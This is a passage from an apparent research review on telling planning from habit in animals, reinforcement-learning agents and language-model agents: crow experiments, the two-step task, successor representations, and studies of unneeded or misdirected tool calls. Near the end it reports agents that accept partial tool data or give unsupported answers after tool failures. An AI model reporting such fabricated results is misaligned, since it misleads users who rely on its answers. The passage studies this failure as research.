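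Neither study tested enough birds to show how common the ability is in the species. Planning results from one corvid species also don't always hold in another. The review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes scrub jays that appeared to store food where they expected to get none the next morning, but this result did not replicate in Canada jays.

For these reasons, calling the crow evidence "conclusive" is too strong. It shows that some crows can choose a tool based on what they remember about things out of sight, which a chain of responses driven only by visible cues could not do. But the crows could still be using learned responses to remembered cues.

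### Hidden rooms in the key-and-door world

The same test is easier to run properly on an artificial agent. Suppose the agent starts in a central room with four rooms around it and can see only the room it is in. A key opens any lock of the same colour. The agent first visits every room without being able to take anything, then returns to the centre and receives a red key.

Two of the rooms contain a red box each, one with a blue key inside and the other with a green key. A third room contains the door to the target. The experimenter changes only the door or what lies behind it:

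| Trial | Door to the target | What a planning agent does first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden steps | Blue | Opens the box with the blue key |
| Hidden steps, reversed | Green | Opens the box with the green key |
| Shortcut | Red | Takes the red key straight to the door |
| No reward | Blue, with no target behind it | Leaves both boxes shut |

Neither of Vonk's rules helps the agent choose a box. The key in its hand fits both boxes, and each contains a key it doesn't have. The right choice depends on the colour of a door it can no longer see. The last trial type tests the goal as well as the route, provided the agent has a reason to avoid extra steps.

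An agent could still learn a rule for this layout, such as going to the blue key after seeing a blue door. A longer sequence makes such a rule harder to learn. For example, the blue key might open a blue box containing a yellow key that opens the door, while the green key leads to a useless key. The first choice then depends on a link two steps later. With ten colours there are 5,040 sequences of four different colours, so the experimenter can train the agent on some and test it on others.

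The shortcut also needs careful design. In training, the agent should use red keys only to open boxes, and keys of other colours to open both boxes and doors. It then has the information to work out that a red key will open a red door, but it has never been rewarded for using one that way.

Tests of AI agents can avoid most of the statistical problems in the crow experiments. The experimenter can stop the agent from learning during the test, fix the number of layouts in advance instead of letting the agent continue until it passes, and score only its first choice in each layout.

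### Agents that can see only part of the world

Animal-AI is the closest thing to an animal laboratory for artificial agents. It is a three-dimensional arena in which an agent sees the scene in front of it and collects rewards that stand in for food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which introduced the arena, notes that the designers left out many tasks that some animals can solve, because they thought those tasks were too complex for AI at the time.

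*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer version with 900 test tasks in ten levels. In one level, rewards are hidden behind objects, and in another, the lights go out for part of the task. The causal-reasoning level requires the agent to move blocks or other objects to get a reward, and its tasks include a trap-tube. None of the levels, as described, combines a sequence of tools with hidden stages and a shortcut.

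Voudouris and colleagues trained two agents for 25 million steps on one version of each task, then tested them on all three versions. One agent used PPO, the method from the 2019 trap-tube study. The other used Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its environment. They compared both with an agent that acted at random, an agent that followed hand-written rules, and 64 places in an earlier competition:

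| Agent | Place it would have taken |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-v3 | 25th |
| Hand-written rules | 27th |
| Random actions | 60th |
| PPO | 61st |

Dreamer-v3 did better than chance on four levels, but not on causal reasoning or hidden objects. This doesn't show that the agent couldn't plan. The two best competition entries, which did better overall, were customised versions of PPO, so the ranking doesn't separate agents that learn a model from those that don't. Children aged 6 to 10 also found the causal-reasoning and hidden-object levels difficult, even though they can plan.

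An agent with a partial view may fail because it doesn't recognise the object in a 64-by-64-pixel image, steers badly, or hasn't found the reward often enough to learn from it. Lack of memory is the most troublesome cause. A policy that maps only the current image to an action can't use what was in another room, even if it could plan well with everything in view. Its failure on hidden steps would look exactly like that of an agent that only chains learned responses and has lost the cue for the next one.

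Success can also be misleading. The agent with hand-written rules did well on the level where the lights go out, which is supposed to test whether an agent keeps a model of its surroundings. But it detected objects with simulated rays instead of a camera. If the rays worked in the dark, the agent could still detect objects after the lights went out, so its success doesn't show that it kept such a model.

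A simpler test in the same rooms would help the experimenter interpret a failure. The experimenter could show the agent an unlocked room with the target in it, return the agent to the centre and see whether it goes back. An agent that can't do this has a problem with memory or movement, so its score on the locked boxes isn't evidence about its planning. The experimenter could also run the box test with every room in view. If the agent passes that version and fails only when the rooms are hidden, memory is the likely cause.

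Language-model agents raise the opposite difficulty, because it is hard to hide anything from them. The model that sometimes fetched a useless key saw the whole grid at every step. Describing one room at a time would not hide much more, because descriptions of earlier rooms, including the blue door, usually stay in the text the model reads before each action. If the experimenter deletes those descriptions, a planner loses the information too.

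For such an agent, the experimenter can change a single word of the history. Two copies of the model read the same record of the rooms, except that the door is blue in one record and green in the other. If, across many new layouts, the door's colour changes which red box the model opens first, then the first step depends on a condition that matters only at the last step.

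## Can an agent pass these tests without planning?

An agent can pass many of these tests without planning. Each test compares planning with one simpler strategy, and the agent may be using another strategy that produces the same behaviour as planning. Much of what researchers know about this problem comes from the two-step task, a game that Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 to distinguish model-based from model-free control.

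### The two-step task

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes the standard version. On each trial, the player first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to room a 70% of the time (a common transition) and to room b 30% of the time (a rare transition). Option B usually leads to room b and rarely to room a. Each room offers two more options, each with its own probability of giving a reward. These probabilities drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

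Suppose the player chooses A, lands in room b by a rare transition, picks an option there and gets a reward. Every option had a value of 0.5 before the trial, and the learning rate is 0.5.

- A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the reward. The value of A rises to 0.75 and B stays at 0.5, so the learner tends to repeat A.
- A model-based learner credits the option in room b, whose value rises to 0.75. It then works out that A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and B is worth 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675. It tends to switch to B, because B is the better way back to room b.

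Both learners sometimes choose the lower-valued option in order to explore. With a typical amount of randomness, the model-free learner would repeat A 78% of the time and the model-based learner 38%. One choice therefore tells us little, and researchers look for a pattern over many trials:

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
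| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

People usually show a mixture of the two patterns. Researchers often describe the mixture with a weight w, which is 1 if a player's first choices depend only on model-based values and 0 if they depend only on model-free values.

### The model-based pattern without a model

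In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated agents on the original task and on a simplified version that makes planning more worthwhile. In the simplified version, common transitions happen 80% of the time and each room has only one option. One room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rooms swap these probabilities every 50 trials.

On this version, even the basic model-free agent looked model-based in the standard analysis. The agent was more likely to choose the better option when its stored values already strongly favoured that option. The better option leads more often to rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones, and a planner repeats its choice after both kinds of trial. The agent also repeated its choice after them, but because of a preference it had before the trial. The false pattern disappeared when Akam and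 colleagues included in the analysis whether each choice had been the better one.

Two other strategies are harder to rule out. The first, called reward-as-cue, treats the end of one trial as the cue for the next choice. The agent learns four responses:

- after a reward in room a, choose A
- after a reward in room b, choose B
- after no reward in room a, choose B
- after no reward in room b, choose A.

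These rules reproduce the model-based column of the table above. In the worked trial, the agent got a reward in room b, so it chooses B next without predicting where B leads. Its response chain restarts on every trial, and in the simplified task it earned more reward than either standard model-free agent.

Reward-as-cue differs detectably from planning in one way: its choices depend only on the most recent trial, while a planner's also depend on earlier trials, whose influence gradually fades. The second strategy, latent-state, reproduces this gradual fading. After each trial, the agent updates its estimate of which room is currently better, and it has a fixed response to each possible estimate. Its behaviour looked much like the planner's, and it earned about as much reward. Fitting each strategy to the choices could tell them apart, but each simulated data set had 100,000 trials. Akam and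 colleagues expect this to be harder with real data.

They don't think these strategies explain most of the results with people. Human players learn the rules beforehand and typically complete about 200 trials, so they have good reason to plan and little opportunity to discover such shortcuts. An artificial agent that trains on millions of trials has far more opportunity to discover them.

### Reversing the transitions

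Akam and colleagues suggest sometimes reversing the transitions, so that A usually leads to room b and B to room a. Suppose room b is the better room in the simplified task. Before the reversal, choosing B earns a reward 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Afterwards, that falls to 32%, but an agent with the fixed rules keeps choosing B after rewards in room b. A planner that tracks where each option leads can switch to A.

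*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues, 2021) used this design with mice. The animals poked their noses into ports for water, and 17 mice completed more than 230,000 trials. They behaved very differently in the version with fixed transitions than in the one with changing transitions, which suggests that they used different strategies in each. In the version with changing transitions, they adapted somewhat faster to reversals in the transitions than to reversals in the rewards.

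The evidence of planning also looked different. The usual interaction between transition and reward had no clear effect on the next choice, although it affected choices two or more trials later. Common transitions themselves made the mice more likely to repeat a choice. A planner that has to learn the transitions should also do this, because a common transition confirms its belief about where the option leads. The best-fitting model combined model-based and model-free control with several additions, such as forgetting.

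Reversals don't remove every shortcut. There are four possible conditions, because either room can be better and the transitions can run either way. An agent could learn to recognise all four and store a response to each. With more rooms and options, the list of stored responses soon becomes long. An agent that handles combinations it has never met must combine what it knows about the transitions and the rewards, which is a simple form of planning.

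### Planned sequences that look like habits

The two-step task can also make a planner look model-free. Dezfouli and Balleine argue that people choose between single actions and whole habitual sequences, and that this explains the apparent model-free behaviour in the task.

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain how a player who plans can behave like a model-free learner. Suppose the player decides in advance to choose A and then the left-hand option, whichever room comes up. A rare transition leads to room b, the player chooses left, and a picture of money appears. The picture is the same in both rooms, so a player who ignored the room learns only that this sequence earned money. On the next trial, the player plans to repeat the sequence and chooses A again, as a model-free learner would.

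Morris and Cushman changed the rewards to prevent this. Each final choice now led to its own end point, which paid between −5 and 5 points. A planner could learn what each end point was worth and choose the sequence that usually reached it. If a rare transition led to a reward, this planner should switch first choices, even when planning whole sequences. In two experiments, people still showed signs of model-free control, but also clear signs of planning whole sequences. The original task had therefore mixed two kinds of unplanned behaviour.

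### Stored predictions about where actions lead

An agent with a successor representation can pass the devaluation test without planning. For each action, it stores how often it expects to visit each situation afterwards, with later visits counting for less. Carvalho and colleagues write the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s̃) R(s̃)

where M(s, a, s̃) is the expected number of visits to situation s̃, discounted for delay, and R(s̃) is the reward there. The agent can learn M with the same kind of correction that Q-learning uses for values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes how such learning can produce seemingly model-based choices.

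Suppose an agent chooses between two keys. The red key opens a corridor on the left, which leads to a room with a coin. The blue key opens a corridor on the right, which leads to a room with a gem. The coin is worth 10, the gem is worth 1, and the discount γ is 0.9. After training, the agent has stored these predictions:

| Choice | Left corridor | Coin room | Right corridor | Gem room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
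| Red key | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue key | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The red key is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the blue key 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent takes the red key.

The experimenter now swaps the rewards and puts the agent directly in each room, so that it learns the new values without using a key. The predictions in the table are still correct. With the new rewards, the red key is worth 0.9 and the blue key 9, so the agent takes the blue key on its first try without ever working out a route.

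Next, the experimenter takes a freshly trained agent and swaps the rooms at the ends of the corridors, leaving the rewards unchanged. The agent starts in each corridor and sees where that corridor now leads. It updates its predictions for the corridors, but it still predicts that taking the red key leads to the coin room. The red key therefore keeps its value of 9, and the agent takes it and ends up with the gem. The agent had learned that the red key opens the left corridor and that the left corridor now leads to the gem, but it never combined the two facts.

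The first of these results also shows that an agent can act toward a goal without planning. The agent represented that the red key led to the coin, and it left the key when the coin lost its value. It therefore met the belief and desire criteria without planning a route. In the second test, its belief about the key was out of date, although the agent had enough information to correct it.

### A pair of tests

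Together, the two changes separate three kinds of learner:

| Learner | Rewards swapped | Rooms swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, with stored values | Takes the red key | Takes the red key |
| Successor representation | Takes the blue key | Takes the red key |
| Model-based | Takes the blue key | Takes the blue key |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version for people. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, with a different reward after each sequence. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the last pictures swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting pictures. They haven't seen those pictures since the swap, so they can't have relearned their values by trial and error.

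A learner that fails only when the rooms are swapped may be a planner that learns transitions slowly, rather than an agent with a successor representation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares people's choices with those of several simulated agents, including a model-based one that learns rewards faster than transitions, at rates of 0.9 and 0.3 respectively. In the key example, this agent would adapt to swapped rewards after one visit to each room. But after one visit to each swapped corridor, it would still value the red key at 6.6 and the blue key at 3.3. It would switch only after a second visit, when the values become 4.9 and 5.0. The experimenter should therefore let the agent visit the corridors many times, because more visits help the slow planner but don't change what an agent with a successor representation has stored about the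 keys.

The reward test has a limit too. A successor representation predicts what happens if the agent keeps behaving as before. Suppose the agent has always ignored a cupboard in the right corridor because it was empty, then learns that it now contains something worth 20. The successor representation still predicts zero visits to the cupboard, so the discovery adds nothing to the value of the blue key. A planner would take the blue key and open the cupboard. The alcohol study's third condition, policy revaluation, tests this kind of change.

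Even an agent that passes every version might not plan when it chooses. It could have corrected its stored values beforehand by replaying its memories, first of the corridor leading to the gem and then of the red key opening the corridor. When it next saw the keys, it would only need to look up which had the higher value. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* studies this kind of replay in 24 people. An experimenter could test for it in an artificial agent by preventing any processing between the change and the choice.

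### How an agent was trained and how it chooses

A model-free training method can produce a network whose choices look model-based. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) reported an example in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. Over many episodes, they used a model-free method to adjust the weights of a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next.

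The researchers then fixed the weights and tested the network on the two-step task. It still learned from new rewards and transitions, because each one changed its internal activity. The slow training of the weights had produced this faster way of learning. The network's choices showed the model-based pattern, in that it tended to switch after a rare transition led to a reward.

This result shows that "model-free" can describe how an agent was trained without describing how it chooses. It doesn't show that the network predicted where each option would lead. The latent-state strategy could produce the same pattern, since a network that remembers recent trials is well suited to tracking which room is better. Researchers may have to look inside such a network to find out what it computes, as they have with networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

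*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how model-free training could lead an agent to think before it acts. Its model includes "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but not the world. Training can reinforce these thought actions if they help the agent choose actions that earn more reward later.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Dreamer-v3, one of the agents tested in the Animal-AI arena, trains a policy on imagined experience from its learned model. When it acts, it follows the policy without searching ahead.

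### Language models on the two-step task

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave the task to GPT-3 and reported signs of model-based control. Language models have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran the task and six other psychology experiments on 35 models in *CogBench*. Larger models behaved in a more model-based way, and GPT-4's behavior was significantly more model-based than people's. In five models, asking the model to reason step by step increased the measure of model-based behavior by an average of 65%, and asking it to first step back and identify the relevant principles increased it by 119%. Coda-Forno and colleagues treat this comparison as preliminary, but it supports the distinction between training and choosing because the weights were the same under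 each prompt.

GPT-4 is less likely than a reinforcement-learning agent to have learned the reward-as-cue rules through trial and error, because it had not trained on thousands of trials of this game. But as with devaluation, it may have read about the experiment. The result would be more convincing if the transitions reversed during the game and the setting didn't resemble the published ones.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that an agent must represent the transitions to perform the two-step task. The latent-state agent is a counterexample, because it did as well as the planner without predicting where its choices would lead. Centaur, the language model discussed in the paper, was trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, so it should reproduce their mixture of patterns whatever process it uses. Reproducing that mixture therefore wouldn't show that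 Centaur plans.

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested newer but mostly small models, many of which return a decision without writing out any reasoning. On the two-step task they earned an average reward of 0.49 to 0.55 per trial, while random choice earned 0.50. These scores can't show whether the models planned. In simulations of the original task by Akam and colleagues, the best model-based and model-free agents earned 0.557 and 0.558. Kool and colleagues also found no advantage for planning across a wide range of settings. If the reward probabilities were the same as in the original task, a good learner of either kind would earn about 0.55.

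To learn more, a researcher would have to examine each model's choices after each kind of trial. Planning's lack of an advantage is also a problem for agents that train on the task, because training gives them no extra reward for planning. Kool and colleagues designed a version in which planning earns more, and people planned more in that version than in the original.

### What a pass rules out

A successful result rules out particular strategies, and each of the tests above leaves others possible:

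| What the agent does | What this rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the model-based pattern in the two-step task | Simple stored values, if the analysis accounts for earlier preferences | Reward-as-cue or latent-state |
| Keeps choosing well when the transitions reverse | Fixed responses to where rewards occurred | A stored response to each combination of conditions |
| Adapts at once when the rewards change | Stored values that only direct experience can correct | A successor representation |
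| Adapts at once when the transitions change | A successor representation that the agent hasn't updated | Values corrected by replay before the choice |

The list can't be complete, because a large enough lookup table could reproduce any finite set of correct responses. The plausibility of a remaining strategy depends on the agent's training. An agent that has played the two-step task a million times could easily have learned the reward-as-cue strategy. That explanation is much less plausible for an agent that has never seen the task and succeeds on its first attempts with new keys, corridors and rewards.

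## Do language-model agents call software tools by habit?

Developers train language models on examples of tool calls and reward them for completing tasks with tools. A model could therefore learn to call a search engine whenever a question resembles those that usually came with a search in training, whether or not the result would help.

Evidence from 2026 studies is mixed. The layout and wording of the prompt strongly affect whether a model starts a tool call, and agents make many calls they don't need. But when a call visibly fails, agents rarely keep repeating it, and they often find another way to do the task.

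### How a model produces a tool call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied this process mainly in Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. The user's request came after three kinds of text:

- *Role instructions* told the model that it could call functions to help the user.
- *A tool description* gave the tool's name, purpose and inputs. The tool here wrote a file, and it needed a file path and the content.
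- *A format template* showed how to write a call, with the tool's name and inputs between an opening and a closing marker.

The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the first token is the marker that opens a tool call, the model then writes the tool's name and inputs; if it is an ordinary word, the user gets a written answer. In this setup, a single token therefore shows whether the model decided to call a tool, and researchers can measure the probability of that decision. Gong and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning mode, so it wrote out no reasoning before deciding.

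### One verb that decides the call

Gong and colleagues built 500 pairs of programming requests that differed only in their verb. A request to "write" a function led to a tool call, while a request to "discuss" the same function led to a written answer. They kept only pairs that showed this contrast, so we can't use the pairs to estimate how often changing the verb has this effect.

They then removed parts of the prompt and measured the probability of a tool call on 200 tasks. Neutral requests used verbs such as "consider" or "handle", and analysis requests used verbs such as "discuss" or "review".

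| Text before the request | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool description | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |

When the prompt kept only the template and no longer described any tool, the model still almost always started a call. This is the most reflex-like result in the study. However, a prompt that explains how to write a function call and says little else may amount to an instruction to write one. The measurement also stopped at the first token, so it doesn't show which tool the model would have named.

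Adding the tool description made the model much less likely to call the tool when the user asked for analysis. Part of this effect came from the extra text, since unrelated text of the same length lowered the probability of a call from 0.41 to 0.16.

The effect of the verb is weak evidence of habit, because different verbs ask for different things. A user who asks to discuss a function hasn't asked for a file. Gong and colleagues checked this by changing the tool. When requests used the verb "review", the model called the tool 4% of the time if the tool wrote files, but 100% of the time if it submitted reviews. This means the model was responding to both the request and the tool, not to the verb alone.

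When requests used the word "write", the model called the file-writing tool in 100% of the requests that offered it and the review tool in 34% of the requests that offered that one. Calling a review tool to write a function looks more like habit than calling a file-writing tool does, unless the model meant to submit the function through the review tool.

### A switch inside the network

Gong and colleagues also measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two requests in each pair, at one point in the network just before the reply began. Adding this difference to the activity made the model start a tool call on every analysis request in a separate set of pairs. Subtracting it stopped every call on the requests to act.

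The switch worked less well in long customer-service conversations, where the model had 16 to 43 tools and thousands of words of history. Subtracting the difference stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced calls at 70% of the points where the model would otherwise have written text. A random change of the same size altered at most 1.5% of decisions. Six other models had a similar switch, though its strength varied.

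Further analysis suggested that the prompt creates a tendency to call tools, and that verbs such as "discuss" suppress it. When the researchers silenced five internal features that contributed most to the suppression, the rate of tool calls on analysis requests rose from 3% to 25.5%. Similarly, in the simulated agents of Moskovitz and colleagues, a second process had to override a default response.

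But the switch alone doesn't show whether the call is a habit or a goal-directed action, because something in the network has to change the first token in either case. Cutting the nerves to a rat's paw would likewise stop both habitual and goal-directed lever presses. To learn which process controls the switch, a researcher has to change what the call would achieve.

### Calls that add nothing

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models school-level maths problems. They called a problem simple if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without tools. When tools were available, the models made an average of 0.93 calls per simple problem and only slightly more per hard one. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it could solve without tools more than 90% of the time.

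Most models also did worse on simple problems when they had tools, and the frontier models' average fell from 93.2% to 86.4%. Part of that drop could be chance, because Zeng and colleagues had sorted the problems by the models' success without tools. Lucky answers would have put some hard problems in the simple group, and the models would have done worse on those in a second attempt even without tools.

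Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared seven models' use of web search with the best choices in hindsight. In one task, the models had to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs. Llama 3.2 3B searched every time, although its best policy would have searched for 57% of the entities. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched, although its best policy would have done so for 51%. Neither model's decision to search depended on whether it needed help with a particular entity.

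GPT-5.5 came closer to the best rate of 39%, searching for 32% of entities. However, it scored 0.85, no higher than without search, while the best choices would have scored 0.94. Some of that gap is luck, because the 0.94 comes from picking the better of two answers in hindsight, and answers can vary between runs.

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how individual tool calls affected an agent's answers. The agent, built on Qwen3-VL-30B, answered questions about images with tools such as text recognition and object detection. The researchers made it choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. Of these calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer right, 9.9% turned a right answer wrong, and the other 78.3% did not change whether the answer was right. On average, a call raised the chance of a correct answer by only 1.9 percentage points.

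### When an unneeded call makes sense

An agent may call a tool to check its answer. A model that gets a problem wrong 10% of the time may find the mistake by using a calculator. If the call has no downside for the agent, checking is sensible even though it usually confirms the answer.

A call can also prepare for another call. For example, an agent might crop an image so that it can read text in the next step. The crop would leave the agent's answer unchanged, so the before-and-after test would miss its value. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but another of their results suggests that such calls don't make up most of the total. They trained a small classifier to block calls that looked unlikely to help, which cut the average from 2.73 to 1.02 calls per question with little change in accuracy. Blocking many necessary first steps should have lowered accuracy noticeably.

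Training offers another explanation for unnecessary tool calls. Zeng and colleagues found that tool use rose by as much as 65% when training rewarded only a correct final answer. A reward that also took the number of calls into account reduced calls by 66.7% in a smaller model and 60.7% in a larger one without lowering accuracy, so many of the calls had been unnecessary. But unnecessary calls don't by themselves show habit, because a planning agent whose only goal was a correct answer would have no reason to limit its calls, just as an agent has no reason to avoid a useless key on its path.

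Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against a simple habit account in *When Tools Get in the Way*. They asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, with a related but unnecessary tool available. In one condition, the model had just used the same tool for a question that needed it. Unneeded calls then became less common in all six models, although they should have become more common if making one call simply primed the model to make another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, called the tool in 53% of trials, down from 76%. The earlier exchange may have shown the models what the tool was for.

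The tool also caused errors that neither habit nor planning easily explains. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool but only 63.5% with one available, and they often failed without calling it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, yet answered just 23.4% correctly. It could name an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. The tool description had apparently changed which questions the model treated as within its scope.

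### The form of a call and its result

If an agent calls a tool to get information, removing that information should affect its answer. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* using two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to edit images or do calculations. The researchers edited recorded runs before the agent gave its final answer. In one version they kept the tool call but replaced its result with an empty placeholder, and in the other they removed the call but kept the result.

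DeepEyesV2 depended more on its tool calls than on the results they returned. On real-world images, whether it answered correctly stayed the same in 90% of cases when the results were removed. When the calls were removed and the results kept, it stayed the same in 82.8% of cases, about as often as when the model used no tools at all. On one chart benchmark, it scored 88.1 normally, 87.1 without the results and 80.2 without the calls.

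This could mean that DeepEyesV2 had learned to write a call and then an answer, making little use of the tool's output. But a call contains code, and writing code can be a form of reasoning. An agent that has written out the numbers and the operation in a chart problem may be able to finish the calculation itself. Replacing the code with random text of the same form would distinguish between these explanations.

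Thyme's answers matched those from its normal runs slightly better when it kept the results, but this is hard to interpret because Thyme seems to have called tools rarely. Guo and colleagues' analysis of what the calls contributed covered 804 of its runs, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2. If most runs had no call to edit, their answers would match for that reason alone.

Guo and colleagues also found that 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96% of those Thyme solved with tools, could be solved by either the same agent without tools or a separate text-only model. They say that much of the tool use looks like a "learned reflex". The overlap shows that the tools added little, but an agent can't know in advance which calls will be unnecessary. Counting a success by either alternative also makes overlap more likely.

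Other agents depend heavily on tool results, and one model tested by Liu and colleagues relied on them too much. When the researchers inserted a false tool report that a visible object was absent, the model's probability of answering that the object was visible fell from 0.99 to 0.14. An instruction to distrust tool reports that contradicted the image raised that probability only to 0.46.

### A signal of need that doesn't control the call

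An agent might make unnecessary calls because nothing in it distinguishes the questions it can answer without tools from those it can't. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found such a distinction in six models. They recorded which tasks each model failed without tools. Then they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the model's internal activity, to predict those failures before the model began its reply.

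Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It also did well among tasks of the same difficulty level, so it was not merely separating easy tasks from hard ones. Yet the models made poor use of this information. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose a sentence to start the model's reply, such as one saying that it could solve the task directly. This reduced calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7%.

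This resembles a failure of goal-directed control in which an agent has the relevant information but doesn't combine it with what it values. But the resemblance doesn't show that habit takes over, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Expecting to fail without help is also different from representing what a particular tool will return.

### Choosing the wrong tool

In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues examined situations in which an agent could continue with different tools. In 49% of them, the tool the model preferred had a lower success rate than an alternative. Choosing at random would do about as well if each comparison involved two tools.

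The agent may choose poorly because it plans using wrong predictions of each tool's effects. The success rates also depend on what the agent does later, so a sensible first choice can look bad if the agent makes mistakes afterwards. If the researchers estimated the rates from few runs, random error would also bring the result closer to 50%. To test whether the preference is a habit, an experimenter could tell the agent that one tool now returns something different and see whether its choice changes.

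### Breaking the tool

A broken tool tests whether later steps depend on what the earlier ones achieved. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with files, databases and other tools, and made calls fail in nine ways. The agents were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every task had another route to the answer. These are the results for four of the faults, out of 2,100 runs in all:

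| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Reported failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| File or data not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Call timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Only part of the data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

The first row is the best evidence that agents changed course. Repeating that call always failed, so agents usually had to try another route to get a correct answer. In a small share of all runs, the agent never made the call that would have failed. Agents also seldom kept repeating a visibly failing call when that couldn't fix the fault, retrying the same one three or more times in only 129 of 1,535 such runs.

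The agents did much worse when the tool returned partial data without an error message. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents typically accepted such data at once and based their answers on it. In one example, an agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had added up only half the rows.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found the same contrast with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an inserted fault, partly because the tools sometimes produced real errors. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to error messages than to the content of results.

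An error message could be a cue for a learned response, such as trying another tool or apologising. Even so, the agent's next step depends on what happened, and finding another way to get the answer requires more than apologising does. Accepting a wrong value is also weak evidence of habit, since a planning agent that trusts its tools would do the same. In a better test, the tool would return a value that contradicts something the agent has already read. An agent that uses results to pursue its goal should then have a reason to check the value.

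One of Kraishan's faults directly tests whether agents mindlessly repeat calls. A tool appeared to be missing on one call, but later calls worked normally, so repeating the call should have succeeded. After this fault, agents reached the same final state as in a normal run in only 39.9% of trials, while two normal runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time. The agents may have believed the tool was missing and stopped using it, although it still worked. In up to 22.2% of trials, agents returned to the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault, but they rarely repeated exactly the same call.

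The wording of a task can also make an agent seem to ignore a warning. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents warned about a suspect result still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. A short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. Without it, the agents may have assumed they had to give a number.

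### Charging for a call or giving the answer first

An agent that pursues a goal and has reason to limit its tool calls should drop the least useful ones first. Sun and colleagues ran a mild test of this by telling models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also dropped calls that it needed. For each call it dropped per task, its accuracy fell by 42.4 percentage points on hard tasks and 17.3 on easy ones. Llama 3.3 70B cut calls more sensibly, making 0.51 fewer per easy task and 0.34 fewer per hard task. Its accuracy barely fell on the hard tasks and rose slightly on the easy ones.

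The models faced no penalty for making calls, and the word "sparingly" could have cued them to make fewer. A stronger version would deduct a stated number of points for each call and vary that number. As the penalty rose, a goal-directed agent should first drop the calls that merely checked an answer and keep those it needed. Wu and colleagues simulated a limit on calls by scoring only the first calls each model made. The models saw each question separately, so this scoring can't show whether they would have saved calls for harder questions.

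The experimenter can also supply the result of a call in advance. Suppose an agent usually searches for a customer's number, uses it to look up the customer's balance, and then writes the balance to a file. In the test, the request already contains the current balance from the same database. A planning agent should write the file immediately, especially if it is charged for each call. An agent whose search is a learned response to the request would still search first.

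Two variations would show whether the agent is using the information or making fewer calls only because the request is longer. If the request gives another customer's balance, the agent should still make all three calls. If it gives only the right customer's number, the agent should skip the search but still look up the balance.

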